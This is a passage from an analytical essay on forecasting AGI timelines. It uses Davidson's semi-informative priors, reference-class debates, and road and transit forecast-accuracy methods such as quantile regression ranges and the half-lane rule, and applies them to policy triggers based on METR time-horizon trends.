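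The estimate also depends on what counts as a try. With p at 1/300, Davidson gets a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if he counts calendar years, 8 percent if he counts researchers' working years and 15 percent if he counts growth in computing power. The last two figures are higher because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were growing unusually fast, so more tries fall in the years up to 2036. His overall estimate is 8 percent, and he finds anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

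A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, made the more basic objection that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, or to give it a probability. A fairly good reply is that one can choose p, the probability that the first trial succeeds, by estimating how likely success was within, say, the first 50 years. The results then hardly depend on whether a trial lasts a year or a month, but the estimate is still mostly a guess.

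### What the model leaves out

The isolated forecaster knows nothing about what AI can do. With p at 1/300, this forecaster's estimate of the chance of AGI in the next year falls from 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 370 at the end of 2026, because six more years have passed without AGI. A forecaster who had watched AI learn to write software and prove theorems in those years would be unlikely to have lowered their estimate.

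Davidson acknowledges that the model excludes this evidence, which some people consider the most important. He offers the result as a prior, a starting probability for the forecaster to update. To do so, the forecaster multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI is near than if it is not. Suppose recent progress is 20 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will not. With p at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 2.6 to 35 percent, and with p at 1/50, it rises from 7.8 to 63 percent. The updated probability still depends on the reference class, but it also depends on the factor of 20, which no reference class can supply.

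This explains part of the gap between the table and current forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent chance that white-collar work is automated before 2028. Its members relied almost entirely on evidence that the isolated forecaster never sees. So the low numbers in the table don't show that their forecast is wrong, but they do show how strong that evidence has to be.

### Correcting a date by past errors

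A reference class of forecasts works even though no one has built AGI, as long as people have made similar forecasts and some of those have resolved. For example, the LEAP experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2050, which is 24 years away. Dividing those 24 years by the pace ratio of earlier forecasts gives a corrected wait, and therefore a corrected date.

The survey for 2025 provides six pace ratios, each of which is the actual progress from the starting value divided by the forecast progress. Progress is measured in log-odds for percentage scores and on a logarithmic scale for revenue. The ratios are 0.5 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.0 for FrontierMath, 1.1 for RE-Bench, 1.4 for OSWorld, 1.5 for revenue and 1.9 for Cybench. Their median is 1.2, which shortens the 24 years to 20 and moves the date to 2046.

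Other forecasts lead to very different corrections:

| Earlier forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Pace ratio | 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem (researchers, 2024) | 29 years | 21 months | 17 | 2027 |
| 94% on FrontierMath (Todd, 2025) | about 5 years | about 1.5 years | 3.3 | 2033 |
| Survey for 2025, median of six questions | – | – | 1.2 | 2046 |
| *AI 2027*, as graded in mid-2026 | – | – | 0.75 | 2058 |
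| Driverless cars for ordinary people (Sergey Brin of Google, 2012) | 5 years at most | 8 years | 0.6 | 2064 |
| Machines that can do any human work (Herbert Simon, 1965) | 20 years | over 61 years | below 0.33 | after 2099 |
| Commercial fusion power (John Cockcroft, 1958) | 20 years | over 68 years | below 0.29 | after 2107 |

The recent AI record mostly moves the date earlier, and the record of late technologies moves it later. Simon was one of the founders of AI research, so even "forecasts about AI" can move the date either way, depending on the decade. For driverless cars, the table counts the wait until Waymo opened its service to the public in a small area near Phoenix in 2020. Counting until most people could hail one would lower the ratio.

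None of these dates deserves much trust, and the extreme ones deserve the least. Most rows rest on a single forecast. People remember fusion and driverless cars because they were late, so choosing them as examples biases the estimate toward long delays. The Millennium problem biases it the other way, because it stands out for having come early.

The rows also mix different kinds of forecaster. Cockcroft was presenting his own team's machine, and a few months later he had to admit that it had not achieved fusion. His error is weak evidence about the accuracy of a survey of experts with no project of their own to promote. It would be more reasonable to apply Brin's ratio when the head of an AI company promises AGI in three years. The adjusted forecast would be about five years.

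Extending the trend in forecasters' revisions works no better. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. If the date for outperforming humans had kept moving at that speed, the median in the 2025 survey would have been 2021, four years before the survey.

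### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes the problem in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One blogger dismissed a coming leap in machine intelligence because it belonged to the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson put the same event in a different class and got a different prediction. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with another class and neither has to discuss how AI works.

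Yudkowsky sets a strict standard for a reference class. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he says the outside view means finding out what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". By this standard, the British rail projects and Christmas shopping have a reference class, but AGI does not, because the candidates differ from AGI far more than one railway differs from another.

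Kokotajlo makes a similar distinction in *Taboo “Outside View”*. A reference class needs more cases and a closer match than an analogy, which can rest on one or two loosely similar cases. He complains that people use the good reputation of reference classes to support much weaker reasoning. Someone who doubles a timeline on the grounds that things usually take longer than expected is correcting by intuition, and could probably name a bias in the other direction too. Kokotajlo cites Davidson's four reference classes as a proper use.

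There are two good replies to Yudkowsky. First, forecasters in geopolitical tournaments can also choose among many classes, and the best of them still do well, so the freedom to choose does not make the method useless. This reply is weaker for AI, where superforecasters have a poor record, and most tournament questions close within a year or so. Second, people who reject every class can go wrong just as easily. A participant in the discussion under the post recalled claims that the old rules didn't apply to the dotcom economy, and warned readers to expect similar excuses about AI. Another replied that in such cases people search selectively for a class that supports them, and each commenter is probably right about some people.

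Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AGI mainly because they have different views of how technology has changed in the past, rather than different technical knowledge. If so, someone who sees a history of accelerating breakthroughs and someone who sees a history of disappointed hopes will choose different reference classes in good faith. More facts about current AI systems won't necessarily settle their disagreement.

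### Is it a mistake to call AI unique?

Planners often say that their project can't be compared with others. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) tested whether this belief is associated with worse results. They asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate each project's uniqueness from one to ten. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher, so projects rated ten overran by about 45 points more than projects rated one.

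In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues looked more closely at the 59 projects rated seven or above for uniqueness and found an earlier, similar project in the same organisation or industry for every one. One manager had given a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse program in the Czech Republic. His company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places, but never in that country. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that truly unique projects don't exist.

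The study's link between perceived uniqueness and cost overruns is a fair warning to anyone who says that AI is different without further argument. But the study found no link between perceived uniqueness and late completion in the 108 projects with schedule data, and lateness is what matters for a timeline. The managers also gave their ratings after the projects had ended, so the overruns may have caused the ratings. A manager who has overspent badly has a good reason to remember the project as one of a kind. Finding a precedent for a warehouse program also does not show that AGI has one.

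*The Uniqueness Trap* also describes a harder case. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of closing the country's nuclear power plants, and Flyvbjerg had no data on such projects. The official proposed using the cost risks of roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, assuming that closing nuclear plants would be riskier. The government could then raise the industry's payments as it learned more.

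A borrowed reference class can serve as a minimum only if people know which side of it the new case lies on. This worked for closing a nuclear plant because everyone could agree that it is riskier than building a road. There is no such agreement about AGI. An optimist would say that it will come sooner than a typical ambitious technology because AI can help with the research, while a sceptic would say that it will come later because it is harder than anything on Davidson's list.

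Flyvbjerg and colleagues also recommend breaking a project that has no precedent as a whole into parts that do, and this advice applies better to AI timelines. AGI has never been built, but data centres and power lines have, and their delays are on record. A company's adoption of a new AI tool also resembles earlier IT projects. A forecaster can use reference classes for these parts and other methods for the rest, which is mainly the question of how much computing power and research AGI needs and is the most uncertain part of the forecast.

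### Flyvbjerg's own caveats

In their 2005 audit, Flyvbjerg and colleagues named two limits of reference class forecasting. It may miss extreme outcomes "that lie outside all historical precedents" because it relies on precedent, and the right class is harder to find for "new and unfamiliar technologies". Flyvbjerg repeated both points in his 2006 article for project managers.

They expected the method to help most with projects that are new to a place but use well-known technology, such as a city's first metro. The city's planners have no experience with metros and are likely to be too optimistic, but planners elsewhere have plenty of experience to draw on. AGI would be new everywhere, so both caveats apply to it. Also, no past technology has sped up its own development as much as AI might. If AI does, the outcome could fall outside the whole distribution of the reference class.

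The caveats apply more to classes of events than to classes of forecasts. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) points out that a railway can be physically unique and still be statistically similar to others, in that its forecast is likely to be too high. Similarly, AGI could be unlike any earlier technology while its forecasters make ordinary errors, such as relying on an old trend. But the difference between road and rail forecasts shows that similarity in errors must be demonstrated.

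### Tests for a class

The arguments above, and the infrastructure record, suggest four questions to ask about a class of forecasts before using it to correct a new one:

1. Did the forecasters have similar incentives?
2. Did they forecast over a similar horizon? Errors for next year's score may say little about a date 24 years away.
3. Did they learn about their mistakes as quickly and as often?
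4. Are there enough settled cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out?

Applied to the LEAP panel's date of 2050, they give the following results:

| Class | Incentives | Horizon | Feedback | Settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of next year's benchmarks and revenue | Similar | Much shorter | Much faster | A few dozen, closely related |
| Researchers' dates for AI milestones | Similar | Similar | Similar | Few, and mostly those that came early |
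| Public predictions by AI company leaders | Different | Shorter | Faster | Few, and mostly the loudest |
| Promises about fusion and driverless cars | Different | Partly similar | Partly similar | A few famous failures |
| Ridership forecasts for railways | Different | Somewhat shorter | Similar | Over a hundred |

No class passes all four tests. Researchers' predicted dates come closest, and they will become more useful as more of the milestones are met or missed. Railways have by far the most cases, but they fail the incentives test, and predicting ridership is very different from predicting AI timelines.

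The number of cases can also be misleading. The 20 to 30 projects that Oxford Global Projects accepts as a class are enough only if their errors are mostly independent. If n errors have an average correlation of r with each other, they tell us as much about the average error as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Thirty AI questions with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as three independent questions. Adding 70 more questions about the same years raises that number only to 3.3. Forecasts from different periods would help much more, because a single burst of progress could not affect them all.

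The tests are easier to pass for short-range forecasts. A forecaster correcting a survey's forecast of AI revenue for 2027 can use earlier surveys of the same kind, with the same horizon and incentives, and the results from both earlier years suggest a higher figure. The correction should be modest because it rests on only two years of evidence. To forecast the date of AGI, a forecaster could apply a similar correction to the growth rate for the next year or two, where there is some evidence, and leave the rates for later years unchanged.

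## Ranges, archives and accountability

A forecaster without a good reference class can still give a range instead of a single number, and keep the forecast so that someone can check it later. Road and transit agencies have experience with both, and with outside review, though the evidence that these practices improve forecasts is uneven.

### A range from past errors

Traffic forecasters usually give their clients one number. The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), the road audit also known as NCHRP Report 934, recommends a range instead, using quantile regression to base it on how far earlier forecasts missed. On a chart with old forecasts on the horizontal axis and actual traffic on the vertical axis, ordinary regression fits a line through the middle of the points. Quantile regression fits lines near the edges, such as one with 95 percent of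 the points below it and another with 5 percent below it.

Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, describe the method as minimising "an asymmetrically weighted sum of absolute errors". Let u be a road's actual traffic minus the value on the line, and let q be the share of points that should lie below the line. Each road then adds this penalty:

loss = q × u if u is positive, or (1 − q) × |u| if u is negative

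With q at 0.95, the penalty is 0.95 for each vehicle by which a road's traffic exceeds the line and 0.05 for each vehicle by which it falls short. Suppose 10 of 100 roads lie above the line. Raising the line by one vehicle cuts the total penalty by 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 and adds 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, so the line should go up. Once only five roads remain above it, the reduction and the addition are both 4.75, so there is no further gain from raising it.

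The National Academies fitted five lines to their road data. In this table, F is the forecast in vehicles a day, and the last two columns apply the unrounded equations to a forecast of 30,000:

| Percentile | Equation | Actual traffic | Percent difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −827 + 0.62F | 17,898 | −40% |
| 20th | −434 + 0.81F | 23,843 | −21% |
| 50th | 37 + 0.94F | 28,269 | −6% |
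| 80th | 1,396 + 1.05F | 33,040 | +10% |
| 95th | 2,940 + 1.42F | 45,578 | +52% |

The 90 percent range is therefore about 17,900 to 45,600. It is probably too wide for a whole project, because the researchers fitted the lines to single road segments, whose errors partly cancel when averaged over a project. The range was also built to contain 90 percent of the old data, so a real test would apply it to roads that opened later.

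A more detailed version uses facts known in advance, such as the type of road and the years until opening. In one of the guidance's examples, an agency forecasts 50,000 vehicles a day for a new freeway opening in ten years, and the range from the 20th to the 80th percentile is 45,000 to 54,000. But the same coefficients give a 5th percentile of about 45,300 and a 20th of about 44,500, which is impossible because the 5th percentile can't be higher than the 20th. The method fits each percentile's line separately, so the lines can cross where data are thin, and the audit had only 28 new roads. For unusual projects, the simple equations seem safer.

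Some forecasters prefer to run their travel model several times with different assumptions about jobs or population. This captures the effects of congestion, but they have to guess how wrong each assumption could be. Past errors also reflect causes that nobody anticipated, though not causes that have yet to occur. Hoque gives the example of self-driving cars, whose effect on a forecast for 2040 doesn't show up in data on roads already open.

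Hoque fitted a similar model to transit projects. For a city-centre light-rail line forecast to carry 15,000 passengers a day, the model's 90 percent range is 1,600 to about 26,200. The range is this wide because past errors were that large, though a city may find it useless.

### Would another number change the decision?

The National Academies call a forecast good enough if officials would have made the same decision had they known the actual traffic. The main decision for a bigger road is the number of lanes, so planners have an old rule that a forecast should be accurate to within half a lane.

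To apply the test, one converts daily traffic into lanes:

lanes per direction = daily traffic × share in the peak hour × share in the busier direction / usable capacity per lane

The result is then rounded up. For an urban freeway, the audit's defaults are 9.7 percent of traffic in the peak hour and 55.8 percent in the busier direction. A lane can carry up to 2,400 vehicles an hour, or about 2,200 after allowing for uneven flow. Trucks would reduce this further, but the examples below ignore them.

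If the forecast is 40,000 vehicles a day, the 90 percent range is 24,100 to 59,800, which requires between 0.6 and 1.5 lanes in each direction. A freeway has at least two, so nothing in the range changes the decision. If the forecast is 60,000, the range is 36,600 to 88,200. Two lanes in each direction are enough for the forecast traffic, but traffic above about 81,600 would need a third. Based on the fitted lines, the chance of that is between 5 and 20 percent, so the agency might build two lanes each way and leave room for a third.

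When the researchers ran this kind of calculation on 3,912 road segments, 37 needed more lanes than the forecast implied and 158 needed fewer. The other 95 percent of forecasts gave the right number. That is reassuring, but the test was easier than it sounds because almost half the projects were for repaving, where the number of lanes was probably not in question. The researchers also lacked data on traffic speeds and assumed the maximum capacity for each lane, which reduces how often extra lanes are needed.

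Errors on one side may also do more harm than errors on the other. *Half-lane rule and extensions in project-level traffic forecasting*, quoting an earlier American guide, advises planners to demand more confidence when a mistake would be costly or irrevocable, and to ask whether a large error on one side would be acceptable. The loss function can weight the two sides differently. If each vehicle above the planned capacity adds four times as much loss as each vehicle below it, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the agency should plan for the 80th percentile. For the 60,000 forecast, that is about 64,700 vehicles, which still fit in two lanes.

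### What agencies should save

A range based on past errors requires a record of past forecasts. Incomplete records were one reason why the road audit could use only about half its projects, so the National Academies recommend that agencies save each forecast when they make it, at one of three levels:

| Level | What to save | Which projects |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The forecast, its date and method, the model version, later traffic counts, planned and actual opening year, cost | All |
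| Silver | Also the assumptions, such as population and fuel prices, and a plan for collecting data after opening | Large or novel ones, and a sample of ordinary ones |
| Gold | Also the model and its inputs, so that someone can rerun it | Unique or novel ones, and a sample of ordinary ones |

The researchers managed to rerun all three archived models that agencies gave them, including work from 15 or more years earlier. Several of their colleagues had thought the gold level was impractical because software changes so much between a forecast and the opening of a road.

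They used these models, or estimates of how strongly traffic responds to each input, to check what the forecasts would have been with the right figures for things like employment, population and fuel prices. The National Academies report these differences from forecast:

| Project | Original | With corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60% | −56% |
| Eastown Road Extension, Ohio | −43% | −28% |
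| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27% | −8% |
| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston | −16% | −10% |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5% | −6% |

By the researchers' own figures, correcting the inputs removed most of the error in only one of the five cases, though they write that it did so in four. That case was Cynthiana, where forecasters had expected far too much traffic from outside the area. The error on the Florida bridge hardly changed, and the researchers could not explain it. In a sixth case, a toll road in San Diego whose operator went bankrupt, the surviving documents were too poor for the researchers to measure the effect of any input.

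Archives help researchers find some causes of error, but there is little evidence yet that agencies with archives forecast better. The agency with the most complete records in the audit had smaller errors than the others, but it also had many routine projects. The National Academies argue that regular public reports on accuracy would remove any incentive to "nudge" a forecast, which is plausible, but they did not test it with their data. They acknowledge that keeping archives takes money and effort. Some agencies may also prefer not to keep old forecasts, because a record of errors can be embarrassing.

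### Review, lawsuits and penalties

The best evidence for outside review comes from US transit. In 2001 the Federal Transit Administration introduced new analytical tools and began to examine ridership models more closely. In Hoque's data, ridership averaged 46 percent below forecasts made before this change and 18.8 percent below later ones. Agencies that receive a federal grant must also study the project's results two years after it opens.

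Hoque says only that the extra scrutiny "may have" caused the improvement. The types of project and the rules for awarding grants were changing too, and no comparable group of American transit agencies was exempt from the new rules. The explanation is still fairly convincing because forecasters discovered serious errors in their own models when they had to check them using the agency's software.

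Investors in toll roads have sued over traffic forecasts. The best-known case concerns Clem7, a road tunnel in Brisbane that opened in 2010 with far less traffic than forecast. Investors sued the forecaster, the engineering firm AECOM, which settled in 2015, so no court decided what a careful forecast would have looked like. The National Academies cite a 2013 paper that counted three lawsuits then under way over toll-road forecasts. In 2012, the Australian government had warned that "inaccurate and over-optimistic" forecasts threatened investors' confidence.

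A handful of cases can't show whether forecasters became more careful. Lawsuits also discourage overestimates but not underestimates, because investors lose money when a forecast is too high, while few people sue over a road that is too busy. A forecaster who fears a lawsuit may therefore aim low, or add so many warnings that the forecast is useless.

Flyvbjerg has proposed that governments publish forecasts with independent reviews of them, and that forecasters who repeatedly deceive the public face professional or even criminal penalties. He also wants private investors to supply at least a third of a project's capital without a government guarantee, so that someone with money at stake checks the numbers. The toll-road record gives some reason to doubt the last proposal. Many of those roads had private lenders or investors, and their traffic still averaged 23 percent below forecast.

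Penalties would require a way to tell lies from bad luck. If the National Academies' ranges are right, traffic will fall short by 40 percent or more in 50 of every 1,000 honest forecasts of 30,000 vehicles, so one bad miss does not prove that a forecaster lied. A run of misses can be much stronger evidence. If a forecaster's errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that ten projects in a row fall short is about 1 in 1,000. But selection bias and recessions can also produce such a run, and nobody would notice it without an archive.

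### Ranges for AI forecasts

The road equations rest on thousands of segments, and AI forecasting has only a few dozen settled questions. With so few cases, one can simply use the smallest and largest past errors as the ends of the range. If the past errors and the next one are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one has this chance of falling outside:

chance of falling outside = 2 / (number of past errors + 1)

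The 2025 survey provided six pace ratios, from 0.5 to 1.9. If someone forecasts that AI will reach a milestone in 12 months, these ratios give a range of about 6 to 24 months, which should contain the actual time 71 percent of the time. A 90 percent range would need 19 such ratios. Actual coverage would be lower than these percentages, because errors from the same year are closely related. The ratios also can't support a range for 2040, since all six come from forecasts about one year ahead.

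Forecasters can instead state their own range and let others score it. Adding the losses for the two ends gives a simple rule:

score = chance left outside at each end × width of the range + distance by which the outcome missed the range

Lower scores are better. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of the year had a range of 15 to 40 hours, with a 20 percent chance that the outcome would fall below it and a 20 percent chance that it would fall above. The range spans 1.4 doublings, so the forecast scores 0.28 if the outcome falls inside. If the outcome is 100 hours, the forecast misses by 1.3 doublings and scores 1.6. A range of 15 to 124 hours, wide enough to include the fastest trend, would score 0.61 for any outcome inside it. Cotra's narrower range scores better than this one only if the year ends below about 50 hours.

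If judges only counted how often ranges contained the answer, a forecaster could win by giving very wide ones. This score discourages that by always penalizing width.

### Panels, self-grading and stable tests

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, is the closest thing to an archive of AI forecasts, because it records answers before the outcome is known. If the panelists answer the same questions for many years, researchers can measure how errors grow with the forecast horizon, as Hoque did for roads. Until then, they can only measure how accurate the panelists' short-range forecasts are.

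The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario in public. Transit agencies also evaluate their own projects, but under federal rules. Without such rules, forecasters who grade their own work can change which predictions count. The AI Futures Project did this between two gradings, for sensible reasons. It would be better to fix the list of predictions, their weights and the grading dates when the forecast comes out, and to let an outsider do the grading.

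Forecasters who publish their model and its inputs come close to the gold level, because others can later replace an input that proves wrong, as Scott Alexander did with Cotra's model. An executive who names a year in an interview gives others no model or inputs to check.

All of this depends on tests that stay the same. A forecast of a benchmark score should name the version of the benchmark and say what happens if its maintainers change or retire it. When they introduce a new version, they could run new models on both versions for a year or two, so that others can convert old forecasts to the new version. No benchmark stays useful forever, because models eventually solve nearly everything in it. Forecasts of revenue or hours of use stay usable longer, though they measure adoption rather than capability.

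Outside review is harder for AI than for transit. The Federal Transit Administration can demand a city's model because the city wants a grant, but few outsiders have such power over an AI company. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic kept much of it out of the published assessment. Large investors or governments could make better access a condition of funding or permits.

Lawsuits and penalties are poorly suited to AI forecasts. Investors might sue a company that oversold its plans, but most recent capability and revenue forecasts were too low. No one can sue a survey respondent for being too cautious, and if volunteers faced penalties for honest mistakes, they would stop answering. Penalties make more sense for false data, such as a company giving an evaluator invented test scores.

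### Tying a decision to a range of dates

Suppose a government wants an inspection system in place before AI can do software tasks that take a person 160 hours. METR's three trends put that date in February 2027, August 2027 or July 2028. The latest safe starting date depends on how long the preparation takes:

| Preparation | Fastest trend | Middle trend | Slowest trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | January 2027 | July 2027 | June 2028 |
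| 12 months | February 2026 | August 2026 | July 2027 |
| 24 months | February 2025 | August 2025 | July 2026 |

In December 2026, a government that needs 24 months should start at once, whichever trend it believes. More forecasting would not change that decision, just as it would not for the freeway with a forecast of 40,000. A government that needs one month can wait a few weeks for more data. The forecast matters most in the middle row, where two of the three dates have passed and the third is seven months away.

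The choice here depends on how bad each mistake is, so the loss function used for the lanes also applies to dates. Suppose each month without inspections after AI reaches the threshold is nine times as bad as each month of having inspectors too early. Being ready a month sooner then avoids a loss of 9 if AI would otherwise reach the threshold first, and adds a loss of 1 if it would not. The expected losses balance when AI has a 10 percent chance of getting there first, so the government should aim for the 10th percentile of the forecast rather than the median.

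Published timelines often give only a median, which isn't enough for this calculation. Two forecasters could both give a median of 2040 even if one sees a 10 percent chance by 2028 and the other sees none before 2035. Panels would help governments more if they always reported an early percentile too.

A government can also act when AI reaches a certain measured level instead of on a certain date:

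trigger level = threshold × 2^(−preparation time / doubling time)

If the threshold is 160 hours and preparation takes 12 months, the trigger is 9 hours on the fastest trend, 23 on the middle one and 44 on the slowest. A government using this rule doesn't need to predict when AI will reach the trigger, but it still needs an estimate of the growth rate and a reliable measurement. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, so only the 9-hour trigger is usable now. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have passed it in February 2026, though that measurement was very imprecise.

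A government can act on weaker evidence when a measure is cheap and easy to reverse, such as asking companies to report their test results. A ban on large training runs would do much more harm if it came too early, so a government may want stronger evidence first. It could still draft the law in advance, much as a road agency can leave room for a third lane before it needs one.

### AI systems as forecasters

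AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled humans in some tests, but those tests are little evidence of how well they forecast AI timelines. A contest that runs for one summer can only settle questions that close soon, and AI systems are too new for anyone to have checked their forecasts of AI progress ten or twenty years ahead.

Testing AI models' forecasts on past events is difficult. A 2016 model would not have read about later events but would be far too weak to be worth testing, and a 2026 model has already read about what happened. A developer could train a strong new model only on text written before 2016 and ask it about 2026, but would have to keep out every later edit and comment. Even then, the test would cover only one decade of AI history, and many of the answers would therefore be right or wrong together.

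AI forecasters have practical advantages. They can answer the same thousand questions every month, give a full range for each and write down their reasons. If the company that made a model hasn't retired it, researchers can also rerun it years later with one assumption changed, which they can't do with a human panelist. But asking the same model many times adds little information, because its answers tend to share the same errors.

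The developers also have a financial interest in how fast people expect AI to improve, so it would be wise to compare systems from several companies and publish the instructions given to each. For now, AI forecasters are most useful for questions like next year's revenue or time horizon, where their record can be checked quickly. If an AI system forecasts AGI in 2032 and a human panel forecasts 2050, the system's success in a summer contest is only a weak reason to prefer its date.
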